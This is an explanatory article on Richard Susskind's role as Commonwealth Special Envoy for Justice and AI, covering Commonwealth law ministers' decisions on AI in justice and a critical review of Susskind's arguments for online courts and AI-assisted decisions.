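# Richard Susskind as Commonwealth Special Envoy for Justice and AI

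## The appointment and what it asks of him

Richard Susskind is a British writer on law and technology who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) and the law since the 1980s. On 1 July 2024 Patricia Scotland, then Secretary-General of the Commonwealth, appointed him her Special Envoy for Justice and Artificial Intelligence. The Commonwealth is a voluntary association of 56 states, most of them former British territories. Susskind's task is to help all 56 achieve equal access to justice by 2030 through AI. Access to justice means people's practical ability to understand their legal rights, enforce them and settle disputes. The 2030 date comes from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 aims that the world's governments adopted at the United Nations in 2015, including SDG 16 on peace, justice and strong institutions.

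Scotland and Susskind each gave a reason for the appointment in the Commonwealth Secretariat's official announcement, *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints Prof Richard Susskind Special Envoy for Justice and AI* (2024). Scotland said that progress towards SDG 16 was not on track and that AI could be a powerful tool for getting it back on track "when harnessed properly". She also wanted Susskind to drive forward a declaration on equal access to justice that Commonwealth law ministers had already adopted. Susskind said, without adding a condition like Scotland's, that AI had advanced so much recently that it "will transform" how people find out what their rights are and act on them. Neither named a country, a court or a piece of software.

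Susskind's qualifications for the post are clearer. He wrote his doctorate on AI and law at Oxford in the mid-1980s, according to a speaker biography from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries (OECD's *Richard Susskind*). Later that decade he co-developed what the OECD describes as the world's first fully operational AI system for lawyers. From 1998 to 2023 he was Technology Adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary of England and Wales. Since 2011 he has been President of the Society for Computers and Law, a British association for people whose work involves both fields. His job with the Lord Chief Justice was advisory, as the new one is, but he was advising a single judiciary in a rich jurisdiction, whereas the Commonwealth includes countries as different as India and Tuvalu.

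### The Commonwealth and its envoys

The Commonwealth cannot make law for its members. Its permanent staff, the Commonwealth Secretariat in London, works under the Secretary-General. All 56 member states sit on a Board of Governors through their High Commissioners (the ambassadors Commonwealth countries send to one another), and the board approves the Secretariat's strategic plans, work programmes and budgets (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2026).

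A special envoy is outside that chain. The Secretary-General appoints the envoy to promote one subject and advise on it. Susskind can suggest to a justice minister that a small-claims service should go online, but he cannot require it. A government that agrees still has to fund the service and pass any law it needs.

The policy Susskind is supposed to promote predates his appointment. In 2019 the law ministers adopted the Colombo Declaration on Equal Access to Justice, which Muller and Smout describe in *People-centred justice action by Commonwealth Law Ministers*. The first of its six commitments was to put outcomes at the centre. Heads of government endorsed a Plan of Action in Kigali in June 2022. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Law Ministers mobilise to deliver justice for all not the few* (2022), the plan includes an access-to-justice toolkit, an app for small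 claims courts and a portal for exchanging legal knowledge. By March 2024 the ministers had also welcomed the Secretariat's own work on AI. Susskind therefore joined a programme that already had a list of projects and a deadline, and it is unclear from the announcement which of those projects, if any, are his.

The Lawyer, in *AI guru Susskind wins new Commonwealth role*, described the position as new. The subject was new, but the format wasn't. In December 2020 Scotland had appointed three special envoys and a "champion", whom the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Secretary-General announces four special envoys and champions* (2020) introduced with a portfolio each:

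- Justin Mundy, who had run a sustainability unit for the then Prince of Wales, took climate change, with the job of preparing for the COP26 climate summit and mobilising money.
- Richard Sezibera, a Rwandan doctor and politician, took health and education.
- Prajapati Trivedi, a former economic adviser to the Indian government, took the implementation of all 17 goals.
- Anne Wafula Strike, a British Paralympic athlete, became Champion for Equality in Sports.

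Three more envoys followed in January 2024, for science and technology, for sport and enterprise, and for ageing. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints three eminent women as special envoys* (2024) makes each responsible for supporting all member countries on one issue that fits the SDGs, working with the Secretariat and its partners. Susskind's brief is similar, but it is the only one that specifies both the goal and the technology for reaching it. His work has to involve AI, whereas Mundy was free to decide what would help with climate change.

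Scotland (2024) said more about the purpose of envoys in *Transforming Our Commonwealth*, a report to the heads of government who met in Samoa in October 2024. She wrote that envoys fill gaps in expertise and work "pro bono", which spares national budgets. By then she had seven special envoys and three champions. Susskind's entry consists of his title and one sentence that repeats the task from July, next to a photograph of him and Scotland in London that September.

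The same chapter lists highlights from the envoys' work. Susskind is not in it, which means little because he had been in post for about three months, but the list does show what an envoy can produce. Trivedi had developed a toolkit for managing government performance, and nearly 2,000 officials had trained in it, with separate programmes in six countries. Carol Black, the envoy for ageing, had a roadmap on healthy ageing ready for the leaders nine months after her appointment. Scotland was reporting on her own time in office, and she counted people trained and documents written but did not say whether any government performs better as a result. Still, Trivedi and Black made concrete products on the same unpaid terms.

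Scotland also gave the title to three short-term envoys with a different job. In 2016 and 2017, at the request of member countries, she sent them to Lesotho, Maldives and Zambia to deal with one political problem each.

### Equal access to justice by 2030

SDG 16 breaks down into 12 targets. The one in Susskind's brief is target 16.3, in which governments undertook to promote the rule of law and "ensure equal access to justice for all". The UN Statistics Division, in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), lists three indicators for it:

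- the proportion of victims of violence who reported it to the authorities or another recognised body;
- the proportion of prisoners who have not received a sentence;
- the proportion of people with a dispute in the past two years who got access to a formal or informal way of resolving it.

Only the last of these comes close to what Susskind spoke of in July 2024. Statisticians calculate it from household surveys by dividing the number of people who reached some dispute resolution mechanism by the number who had a dispute, excluding those who chose not to seek a mechanism. This is awkward for an AI envoy, because a tenant who learns from a chatbot that the landlord must return the deposit, and gets it back with one firm letter, has had some justice but has probably not "accessed a mechanism" and so would not count in the numerator.

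For years there was hardly any official data on this indicator. The UN added it only in 2020, and a couple of years later *Target 16.3*, a civil-society assessment by SDG16 Now, counted five countries that had reported on it. SDG16 Now also objected that the official indicators leave out whether the result was just and whether people thought the process fair. The data gap has since narrowed, mainly through private effort. The World Justice Project, an American research organisation, has used its own survey of legal needs to measure more than 60 countries on the indicator. But for the UN's 2026 report, the agencies in charge supplied no account of progress on either disputes or the reporting of violence.

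In 2024, 3.6 million of the world's 11.6 million prisoners were awaiting trial or sentence, according to the UN Statistics Division. That is around 30 per cent, the same share as in 2015. The share fell from 41 to 31 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but rose from about half to almost 60 per cent in Central and Southern Asia, which includes the Commonwealth members India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Better legal information for the public may do little to improve this poor record, because a prisoner on remand usually needs a lawyer and a hearing date.

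Scotland had good grounds for calling the goal off track. Her report to the leaders relied on the 2024 edition of an annual review of all the SDGs, and later assessments agree with it. In September 2025 three UN bodies found that none of the 12 targets under SDG 16 was on course and that 15 per cent of them were going backwards, according to *A Decade Lost* (2025) from the UNDP, the UN's development agency. Reporting has improved, with 56 per cent of countries now reporting on at least one of the targets, up from 23 per cent in 2019, according to IISD's *A Decade Lost*, a Canadian policy institute's summary of the same findings. The SDG Transformation Center's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition of the annual review, finds that at current rates the world will meet none of the 17 goals by 2030 and that SDG 16 is among those furthest behind.

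How many people go without justice depends on what one counts. The usual figure of 5 billion comes from a 2019 exercise, though the World Justice Project was still using "more than 5 billion" in a May 2026 newsletter, *Redefining People-Centered Justice*. The 5 billion figure covers everybody with at least one unmet justice need, as the World Justice Project's *The Global Justice Gap* defines it, including people who have no particular dispute but whom the law fails to protect. The World Justice Project more recently estimated that 1.4 billion people have an unmet civil justice need, over matters such as debts, tenancies and dismissals. This is the better number for judging Susskind's task, because an AI system that explains the law can help someone whose employer has not paid them but can do much less for someone the law doesn't cover.

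Sam Muller of HiiL, a Dutch organisation that studies people's legal problems, gave Commonwealth law ministers similar figures in November 2022, well before the appointment. He said that between half and two-thirds of adults had had at least one justice problem in the previous four years, that slightly less than half got a resolution, and that only 6 to 10 per cent of problems ended up in court (Muller (2022), in *Speech Sam Muller Commonwealth Ministerial Meeting*). If that is right, an envoy who improved only the courts would miss at least nine in ten problems, unless the better courts drew in people who now stay away.

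These figures are all global, but the World Justice Project has also published estimates for 104 individual countries. A baseline for the Commonwealth could start from those.

### What the terms leave open

The only firm term of Susskind's appointment made public is that he is unpaid. Neither the July 2024 announcement nor Scotland's report to the leaders specifies a budget, staff, length of term, reporting duty or measure of success for the role. A private letter of appointment may settle some of these.

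For comparison, in November 2025 Scotland's successor sent Lazarus Chakwera, a former President of Malawi, to Tanzania after its disputed elections. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints HE Dr Lazarus Chakwera as Special Envoy to Tanzania* (2025) gives the dates of the visit (18 to 21 November), the people he was to meet and the senior official who would support him. It also states that the result would guide the Secretary-General's next decisions. A four-day mission is far easier to specify than an open-ended brief on AI, but a long appointment could also have an official to work with and a person to report to.

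Funding is the most important of the missing terms, because AI services cost money to build and run in 56 legal systems. The Secretariat had partners for AI at the time, and Scotland valued four joint projects at more than US$40 million in assistance to member countries. One, with the analytics company SAS, provides software and training for 10,000 learners and educators. Another, with the firm Open Weaver, gives small businesses US$4 million in cloud credits. If Susskind wanted a similar project for justice, he would have to find a partner or persuade the Secretariat to include it in a work programme, which the Board of Governors would have to approve.

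One unpaid adviser cannot reasonably be expected to ensure equal access to justice for 2.7 billion people in under six years, so Susskind's stated task is a poor measure of his success. A fairer measure would be which governments he advised and what they then did. The Secretariat has not publicly committed to this measure or any other.

The Commonwealth has given loose mandates on technology before. Scotland's own report describes one that she inherited. Leaders set up an expert group on information technology in 1999 but did not agree an action plan and a special fund until 2005. Committees then met for years. In 2010 independent assessors found that the few funded projects were only tangentially related to information technology, and the Secretariat closed the programme in January 2014, after spending more than £1 million. Scotland blamed outdated working practices and insisted that the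 original idea had been right. As an outgoing leader, she had reasons to describe what she inherited unfavourably. Even so, the programme took about six years to get from an expert group to an action plan, roughly the time between Susskind's appointment and 2030.

### The post after Scotland

Scotland left office in March 2025. Shirley Botchwey, whom the leaders had chosen in Samoa the previous October, took over on 1 April. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *New Secretary-General Shirley Botchwey pledges to advance Commonwealth values* records her promise of faster and smarter partnerships. Susskind's appointment had been personal to Scotland, in that the announcement called him "her" envoy. The terms also don't specify whether such a post lapses when the Secretary-General leaves. The Secretariat appears to have published no notice renewing or ending his appointment.

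The Commonwealth Secretariat's last clear use of the title was in March 2025, just before the handover, in an account of an event on AI and legal systems. That account wrongly describes him as still advising the Lord Chief Justice, a role he gave up in 2023. The remaining evidence that Botchwey kept him on is a handful of biographies. The OECD's biography for a 2025 event and Intuit's *Richard Susskind*, a speaker page from the same year by an American software company, both include the title but have no exact date. The OECD lists a CBE, a higher honour than the OBE in the Secretariat's account, which suggests that the OECD's biography is the later of the two, though the Secretariat's account may have been out of date on that as well. The Jewish Literary Foundation's *Richard Susskind* also gives the title in the present tense, but is undated. These biographies are weak evidence because speakers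 often supply the text themselves and organisers seldom check it.

Her own practice doesn't settle it either. She has continued to use special envoys, but Chakwera's mission was political troubleshooting and isn't evidence about the thematic posts. The strategic plan under which Scotland made the appointment also ended in September 2025, after a three-month extension, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *2024/25 Annual Results Report* (2025). Susskind was certainly envoy until March 2025 and was probably still using the title later that year, but it is uncertain whether he holds the post in December 2026.

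## What he and the Commonwealth have done on AI and justice since 2024

Susskind's best-documented appearance as envoy was at the Commonwealth Secretariat on 24 March 2025, eight days before Shirley Botchwey succeeded Patricia Scotland as Secretary-General. Lawyers, policymakers and academics met there to discuss AI and access to justice, as part of a series called Rule of Law Conversations. Luis Franceschi, an Assistant Secretary-General, opened the event with an on-screen avatar that copied his appearance, mannerisms and voice.

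Susskind gave the keynote. The Commonwealth Secretariat's account of the day covers it in one sentence, which says he expects AI systems to become far more powerful and their usefulness to grow exponentially, and quotes him as saying that more had happened in the past four years "than in the last 40". He presumably said much more, but the account includes no recommendation from him to governments, no example of a court that uses AI and nothing about the 2030 goal. It also introduces him first as an expert on legal services and mentions the envoy post last, so it's hard to tell how far he was speaking as envoy.

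Afterwards, Susskind joined a panel discussion with David Neuberger, a former President of the UK Supreme Court, who made most of the reported arguments. Fiona Rutherford, who runs the British law reform organisation JUSTICE, moderated. Neuberger pointed out that ChatGPT had passed the bar exam, and suggested that AI could give legal advice or even resolve disputes. He thought people might eventually choose AI over judges, though he considered that unlikely for now.

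The bar exam is weak evidence for the part about judges. Exam questions supply the facts, but a judge hearing a small claim may spend most of the time working out whose version to believe. The word "choose" is also a problem, because the two sides of a dispute may want different things. A tenant might gladly accept a free, same-day decision from a machine, but a landlord who gains from delay has reason to insist on a judge. Still, Neuberger, who used to head his country's highest court, was willing to say in public that litigants might one day prefer something other than a judge.

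The panel then discussed the legal status of machines and whose ethics and values an AI system should follow. One suggestion was that people may eventually be unable to break the law, as with a self-driving car that leaves no opportunity to speed. Speakers also wanted lawyers and judges to learn to evaluate AI systems rigorously enough to give an authoritative view of them.

Members of the audience asked whether AI is truly democratic, since digital skills vary and AI often reflects the problems of the society around it. Neuberger largely agreed, saying these inequities would persist without a concerted effort to make technology more egalitarian. For the Commonwealth, this was the most serious doubt raised that day, because people who can't afford a lawyer often also have a poor internet connection or little practice at dealing with officials online. An AI service could therefore help better-off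 people first and widen the gap between them and the rest of the country. The Secretariat's account includes no reply from Susskind.

Scotland wanted to educate people to learn at pace with the machines. She thought the best model would have AI expand human intellect and consciousness, not replace them. That is difficult to reconcile with what Neuberger had said. A program that explains a tenancy agreement expands the tenant's understanding, but one that decides the case replaces a judge, even if the parties are content with the result. An envoy on justice and AI would need a position on where expanding human intellect becomes replacing it, and the account of the event doesn't include Susskind's.

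### Madrid, Zanzibar and advice to governments

The OECD (2025) listed Susskind as a speaker at the Global Roundtable on Equal Access to Justice, which it hosted with Spain's justice ministry in Madrid from 12 to 14 November 2025. His entry is a biography that gives his envoy title but doesn't connect him with any session.

OECD's *Agenda* (2025) lists a 55-minute session on AI in the justice sector on the second day, an obvious place for him to speak, but doesn't name him there or anywhere else. The topics included AI-assisted triage (sorting people's problems so that each goes to the right service), predictive decision-making, and redress for people harmed by AI systems. Ministers also discussed AI on the first day, which was by invitation only, so it is unclear whether he spoke to them, to the wider conference or to both. The OECD (2025) lists session notes for all three days among the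 event's documents, and these are the most likely place to find a record of his remarks.

No public account of his work as envoy appears to name a government or court that he has advised, so an outsider can't credit him with any particular reform. He may still have advised one, since advice to a minister is usually private and an unpaid adviser has no obvious reason to publish it.

Susskind's most direct documented contact with Commonwealth governments came on 7 March 2024, nearly four months before his appointment, when he spoke online to the law ministers' meeting in Zanzibar. Santhanakrishnan (2024), in *Honorary Life President R. Santhanakrishnan reports on the Commonwealth Law Ministers meeting*, summarises the talk. Susskind told ministers that technology could improve justice systems and that AI would empower citizens and help the rule of law. He also called the technology a little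 scary, because its progress has no finishing line and a machine could already read a human mind. Santhanakrishnan doesn't explain what Susskind meant by that. Susskind added that AI could produce massive wealth and that how societies distributed it would matter.

He was speaking as an outside expert, and he did not repeat these warnings in his statement on his appointment that July. There is no documented link between the talk and Scotland's decision to choose him.

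### What the law ministers decided

Commonwealth law ministers meet about every two years, and AI has come up at each of their last three meetings. Ministers and officials from 31 countries attended the first of these, in Mauritius in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Commonwealth Law Ministers' *Outcome Statement* (2022), they told the Secretariat to "adopt a holistic approach to artificial intelligence" in the justice sector, survey emerging practice across the Commonwealth, and "consider developing principles" in line with Commonwealth values. The ministers also noted that some regions already had initiatives using AI in justice, though they didn't list any.

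At the same meeting, a speaker presenting on courts of the future urged ministers to think of justice as a service. The suggestions included online legal information, partnerships with private companies to extend court services, and hearings in which the parties don't all have to take part at the same time. These ideas are close to those of Susskind, who published a book on online courts in 2019, but the outcome statement doesn't identify the presenter or mention Susskind. Ministers added the conditions that new technologies should safeguard judicial independence and that ethical principles for these technologies should take the risks into account. Independence is a practical worry because in many countries a justice ministry would be buying the software that judges have to use.

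Technology was the theme when ministers from 32 countries met in Zanzibar in March 2024. The Commonwealth Secretariat said a key focus was using it responsibly to improve access to justice, especially for marginalised people. Ministers compared what they had tried at home and complained of the cost. Robert reports in *Commonwealth law ministers address legal tech developments* that they agreed AI's exponential growth called for "urgent action", both to use its potential and to deal with the "grave risks" it poses. They gave the Secretariat the task of helping to develop a comprehensive approach to AI and virtual technology in training and equipping the legal sector. Santhanakrishnan's account of the same item says ministers expressed appreciation for help the Secretariat was already giving.

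On either reading, this is vaguer than the Mauritius request. The Secretariat could finish and hand over a survey and a set of principles, but it's difficult to say when a "comprehensive approach" is complete. Neither Robert nor Santhanakrishnan mentions the survey or the principles. Ministers heard Susskind's talk that day, and he too spoke of exponential growth, but that is very common in talks about AI, and neither writer attributes the decision to him.

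The Fiji meeting in February 2026 was the first since his appointment and the first under Botchwey. The agenda included the role of technology in delivering justice, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat. Ministers from 34 countries recognised AI's "transformative potential" and its "complex ethical, legal, and regulatory challenges", in the words of the Commonwealth Lawyers Association's *Strengthening the Rule of Law for a Resilient Future* (2026). They also agreed that the Commonwealth should take "a leading role" in drawing up common principles, guidance and model frameworks to help member countries use AI responsibly and fairly.

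This wording is from the association's summary of what ministers agreed and may not match their outcome statement exactly. The summary doesn't mention Susskind. The Commonwealth Secretariat's press release, *Commonwealth citizens to benefit from stronger legal protections agreed by law ministers* (2026), mentions neither him nor AI. It covers democracy, disinformation, access to justice for vulnerable groups and the maritime boundaries of countries losing coastline to the sea. Press releases leave things out, so this doesn't prove that ministers ignored the envoy, but there is no documented link between him and the Fiji decision.

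The omission of AI is more telling, because after Zanzibar the Secretariat had publicised ministers' support for its AI work. After Fiji it led with the Nadi Declaration on democratic resilience, which ministers also recommended to the heads of government for their meeting in Antigua and Barbuda that November. The Secretariat seems to have given AI a lower priority in its publicity, while the technology was advancing much faster than in 2024.

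In 2022, ministers asked the Secretariat to consider principles on AI. More than three years later, they agreed that the Commonwealth should lead in developing such principles, along with model frameworks. This was some progress, although the principles were still to come. The model frameworks could matter a lot to a small state with a handful of legal drafters, which could adapt a Commonwealth text more easily than write its own.

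The Secretariat can work faster than this. At the same Mauritius meeting, ministers asked it to start work on a possible model law on digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. Sixteen months later, as Robert reports, it brought a model law to Zanzibar, and ministers approved it for any member to use as it chooses. The drafters had the advantages of a specific product to deliver and existing requirements to build on, from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Principles for AI in justice have to cover everything from a chatbot that explains tenancy law to software that helps a judge decide on bail, and their Commonwealth drafters have a much less obvious starting point.

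In the meantime, the Commonwealth Lawyers Association produced its *Malta Declaration 2025 on the Use of AI* (2025), which commits its signatories to endorse only AI systems "proven to" meet a list of requirements, beginning with the primacy of human life and respect for human rights. Few AI products on sale could meet that standard if "proven" were taken literally. The declaration covers AI in general, including risks to global security. It isn't a decision of the ministers and has no documented connection with Susskind.

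### The Secretariat's tools

The small claims court app is the tool closest to the envoy's subject. It was part of the plan that ministers endorsed in 2022, and the Secretariat had something to present by the Zanzibar meeting. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Millions to benefit from access to justice measures* (2024) describes it as an app for dispute resolution. Santhanakrishnan, however, lists it among four electronic resources for sharing information, which ministers expected to help officials manage legal problems. Neither description mentions AI, and the two could refer to quite different products. The app may be a small online court where a shopkeeper can file a claim for an unpaid bill on her phone and get a decision, or it may be closer to a handbook that tells officials how small claims procedures work.

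Neither names a court that had adopted the app or gives a number of users. The accounts of the Fiji meeting two years later don't mention it, although the Secretariat reported there on other new resources, including tools to reduce the cost of civil litigation and to set up family courts. The app existed in some form by March 2024, but these accounts contain no evidence that anyone has settled a claim with it.

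Two other proposals from Zanzibar were more ambitious: an AI-powered toolkit for officials who draft legislation, and a project to help member countries fully digitise their courts. Ministers welcomed both and asked for progress reports. The court project would probably do more for the public, since a court that still keeps its files on paper has little for an AI system to work with, but it would also cost far more. Neither is among the results that the Secretariat and the lawyers' association publicised from Fiji.

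The Secretariat also runs a web page, *AI and access to justice*, which it calls a central hub for knowledge, policy and best practice. The page is the closest public thing to the survey that ministers requested in 2022. It links to a report on AI in African judicial systems, a case in which a lawyer cited non-existent judgments because of AI, and the European Union's AI regulation. These links could help a court official in a small country get started, but they don't show which of the 56 members use AI in their courts, for what, or how well it works. The Secretariat lists creating "practical guidelines" as an aim, but the page has no finished principles. It links to the March 2025 event without naming Susskind.

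Some of the Commonwealth's more tangible work has come from its members and from lawyers. At Zanzibar, Scotland gave an award to Barefoot Law, a Ugandan non-profit that, by Santhanakrishnan's account, had used technology to provide legal support to a million people. Rwanda's justice ministry won one for an electronic case management system. Both projects predate Susskind's appointment. In March 2025, the month of his keynote, the Secretariat and the Commonwealth Lawyers Association launched a virtual Pro Bono Centre, through which attorneys general and legal advisers in 14 of the least developed member countries can get free advice from leading law firms. The centre was responding to requests by February 2026. It relies on human lawyers, and the association describes no role in it for AI or the envoy.

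## Susskind's case for AI in the justice system

Little of what Susskind has said as envoy is on record, but as an author and speaker he has argued for technology in the justice system for three decades. His argument starts from the idea that people want the outcomes that courts bring, rather than courts themselves. He made this point in a February 2020 talk in London on his book *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), comparing courts to neurosurgeons. According to the Henry Jackson Society's *EVENT TRANSCRIPT* (2020), he recalled telling a group of neurosurgeons that what patients want is health, and that a neurosurgeon is currently the best way to get it for some problems.

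Susskind calls this the difference between process and outcome, meaning how someone does a task and the result people want from it. He thinks lawyers confuse the two. According to Botsford's *Book review*, Susskind's book for general readers, *How to Think About AI* (2025), attributes the confusion to years of training, which tie professionals' status, and often their wealth, to their craft, so they can't picture anyone reaching the same result another way.

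Susskind also argues that most people can't use the present process. He told the 2020 audience that only 46 per cent of people live under the protection of the law, and that Brazil's courts had a backlog of 100 million cases and India's had 30 million. Even in countries proud of their legal systems, he said, an everyday civil dispute costs too much, takes too long and makes sense only to lawyers.

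He therefore objects to comparing AI only with a good lawyer. In a June 2025 interview in the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he distinguished unmet need from poorly met need. People with an unmet need can't afford any help, and he said an AI service is "way better than the nothing they have just now". People with a poorly met need get a lawyer or a court, but a slow or expensive one, and he accepted that in their case the benefits of each method have to be weighed. He added that he wasn't claiming that just anything is better than nothing.

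That qualification matters because bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. If a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that the deadline for a claim has passed, the worker may give up money they could have received. So the argument needs evidence that the outcomes are acceptable, and Susskind has admitted that lawyers don't know how to collect it. Legal Futures' *Susskind ends time as LCJ's tech adviser as he predicts AI future* reports that when he stepped down as adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, he said there was no "systematic method" for comparing legal AI systems and contrasted this with the testing of new medicines. The gap remained in August 2026. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that the justice system measures AI by operational efficiency, not by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

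### The online court

Susskind's main practical proposal is the online court. In 2014 and 2015 he led a group that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body in England and Wales, had asked to look at resolving low-value civil claims online. His 2019 book develops the idea, and the Henry Jackson Society transcript outlines it fairly fully.

The model has two parts. In "online judging", human judges decide cases, but receive the evidence and arguments electronically and reply the same way. Unlike a video hearing, this doesn't require everyone to be present at the same time. The "extended court" is everything else Susskind thinks a court should offer: tools that explain people's rights and options, help them organise their evidence, and give them ways to settle without a judge. Case officers sit between the tools and the judge, and can steer a case towards negotiation or mediation, or tell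 the parties that one side is overwhelmingly likely to win.

All of this needs a short set of rules that a non-lawyer can follow. Susskind quoted a senior judge's remark that any system with a 2,000-page user manual has a problem. He would start with small civil claims and thought the approach could extend to family disputes, tribunals and some criminal cases. He said online could become the default within perhaps a decade.

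None of this requires AI. Susskind pointed to working examples in several countries, the best of them the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, and to the online form for undefended divorces in England and Wales. Courts there used to send back 40 per cent of paper forms, but that fell below 1 per cent once the online form made people complete each page properly before moving on. This is good evidence that software can get people through a procedure, though we can't infer much from it about the quality of decisions in contested cases.

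Susskind also insisted that public legal education is necessary but not sufficient. A person may understand an entitlement perfectly and still not get paid, because the other side responds to the threat of a court order backed by the state's power. By this standard, a chatbot that explains the law does only part of the job, and the harder part depends on governments reforming their courts.

He ended the talk, given more than four years before his appointment, by suggesting general-purpose online court platforms that countries could use instead of building their own. He said he would devote some of his time to this. A shared platform would suit the Commonwealth well, since many of its smaller members have similar legal traditions and little money for software.

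### A tenant's deposit

Suppose a landlord keeps a departing tenant's £900 deposit because of a stained carpet, and the tenant says the stain was already there.

In a traditional court, the tenant has to find out which court to use and which form to fill in, then pay a fee and wait for a hearing date. A lawyer could easily cost more than the deposit. On the day, the tenant takes time off work, brings printed photographs and argues alone before a judge, possibly against the landlord's solicitor. Many tenants would give up the £900 rather than go through this.

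Under Susskind's model, the tenant begins with an online tool that asks when the tenancy ended and what the landlord has said, explains the law on deposits, and lists the photographs and messages that would help. The tenant files the claim and the court sends the landlord an official notice. Some landlords will pay at this point. If this one doesn't, a case officer looks at the photographs and suggests that the parties split the cleaning bill. If they don't agree, a judge reads the file, asks the landlord for the inventory from the start of the tenancy, and posts a decision a few days later.

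Susskind has also proposed a later version in which AI takes over part of the judge's work. A system trained on past deposit cases would predict how a court would decide a new one. If its confidence reached perhaps 95 per cent, the parties could accept the prediction as a binding determination. In 2020 he called this "a possibility worth exploring", but his main proposal was still for human judges to work online.

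Much depends on when the parties have to agree to accept the prediction. If they see it first, a landlord who is 95 per cent likely to lose has little reason to accept it, unless fighting on would cost more than £900. If they have to agree beforehand, the tenant gives up a judge's decision before she knows the prediction. Susskind offered the idea as a way to clear Brazil's backlog, but if predictions that were exactly 95 per cent likely to be right settled all 100 million cases, about 5 million would end differently from how a court would have decided them. His answer is that human judges will never get to those cases. That is a strong answer for a backlog like Brazil's, but a much weaker one in a country where the tenant would otherwise wait three months.

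The best result for the tenant would be to have no dispute at all. Susskind's definition of access to justice is unusually broad because it includes dispute avoidance, which stops disputes from arising, and dispute containment, which stops them from escalating. In the American Arbitration Association interview, he compares this approach to putting a fence at the top of a cliff instead of an ambulance at the bottom. In the deposit case, an app could have photographed the carpet on the day the tenant moved in, or warned the landlord beforehand that the deduction would be unlawful.

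A law requiring a neutral third party to hold all deposits would prevent many of the same disputes without AI. Susskind's reasoning allows for this, since someone who cares only about outcomes shouldn't mind whether they come from software or a law. But his brief as envoy is specifically about AI, which makes it harder for him to recommend such a law.

### Can a machine exercise judgement?

Lawyers often tell Susskind that a machine can't exercise judgement. He replies in a new edition of his 1996 book *The Future of Law*, in a passage that Rose (2026) quotes in *Susskind*. Susskind argues that judgement is a tool people use to manage uncertainty, and that asking whether AI has it is like asking whether submarines can swim. He thinks the relevant question is whether machines can handle uncertainty. He says they "manifestly and absolutely" can, by drawing on the vast data they were trained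 on, whereas a human relies on a small store of personal experience. He concludes that "the judgement objection falls away."

This extends his 2020 criticism of the "AI fallacy", his term for the mistaken belief that a machine can only match experts by copying how they think. His example was Lex Machina, a system that predicted the results of American patent disputes using statistics from about 200,000 past cases, without any legal reasoning. By some accounts, its predictions were more accurate than those of patent lawyers.

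The reply succeeds against the objection as lawyers usually put it. If a system reliably gets deposit cases right, its lack of a human faculty makes no difference to the tenant.

But courts face more than one kind of uncertainty. Whether the stain was there when the tenant moved in is a question of fact, and a machine could in principle estimate the answer better than a judge. The court may also have to decide whether a stain counts as ordinary wear after a four-year tenancy, which depends partly on what is reasonable, and the law leaves that for somebody to decide. Past decisions show what judges have treated as ordinary wear, and for a carpet that is probably good enough. It isn't enough when a case is truly new or the old decisions were unfair, because the parties are then arguing about what a court should do, and a record of past decisions can't settle that by itself.

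A modern language model can also offer an answer to that kind of question and argue for it persuasively. But it lacks the authority to settle the matter, and skill at handling uncertainty doesn't provide that authority. Susskind's reply deals only with competence. A parliament could grant the authority by statute, but it would have to be persuaded on other grounds, such as who is accountable for a wrong decision.

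The distinction between process and outcome is also less clear than Susskind's argument requires. He said in 2020 that people in a dispute often want a chance to put their side, and sometimes want an apology. Being heard by someone who can understand them is part of the process, but it is also much of what some litigants want.

Susskind is more convincing on transparency. In the American Arbitration Association interview, he responded to the complaint that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its answer. He said that judges aren't transparent either, and that they often give "ostensible reasons" which may not be their actual ones. That seems right about psychology, but even ostensible reasons are useful, because the losing side can show an appeal court that they are wrong in law. In 2020 he expected machines to need up to a couple of decades to produce decisions with reasons. Language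 models now write them in seconds, so the remaining doubt is whether those reasons are sound and whether they have much to do with how the model got its answer.

### His forecasts for the 2030s

Susskind's new edition of *The Future of Law*, published in September 2026, reprints the original text unaltered and adds an introductory chapter and commentary throughout. According to Rose, Susskind expects generative AI, which people "rightly use today with caution", to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s. He predicts that most systems will no longer need human supervision, and that a human in the loop, someone who checks or approves the output before it takes effect, "will more likely diminish than improve performance".

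Simple arithmetic shows how the claim about human checking could be true. A system might decide 97 of every 100 claims correctly, and a reviewer might overrule it in ten. If the reviewer corrects two of the three mistakes but reverses eight correct decisions, errors rise from three to nine. Checking helps only when the reviewer can tell which answers are wrong, and that gets harder as mistakes get rarer. A court can't know when review has started to add errors unless somebody measures both the system and the reviewer, and Jones suggests that this isn't happening. A reviewer may still be worth keeping for other reasons, such as giving litigants a person to complain to.

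Susskind has pushed back his forecast for entirely reliable systems slightly. In June 2025 he expected them by 2030, and 15 months later he wrote "the early 2030s". The later date looks cautious for the technology itself, given how quickly models improved in between. Courts are slower to adopt technology, and he allows for that. In Axiom's podcast *How to Think About AI* (2026), he distinguished the advance of technology from its adoption, which regulation, culture or economics can delay.

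Susskind expects AI in the next two or three years to be mainly a productivity tool for lawyers. He told the American Arbitration Association that the larger change, in which people without legal training handle their own legal affairs, won't "click in until the thirties". This forecast is awkward for his mandate because it puts most of the benefit after the Commonwealth's 2030 deadline. People who have no legal help could gain sooner, since a system would only have to be better than no help at all.

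According to Rose, Susskind thinks criminal law might be an exception, but only because society may regard human involvement there as "intrinsically important". He gave a fuller reason in 2020, saying that serious crime calls for public denunciation in a courtroom.

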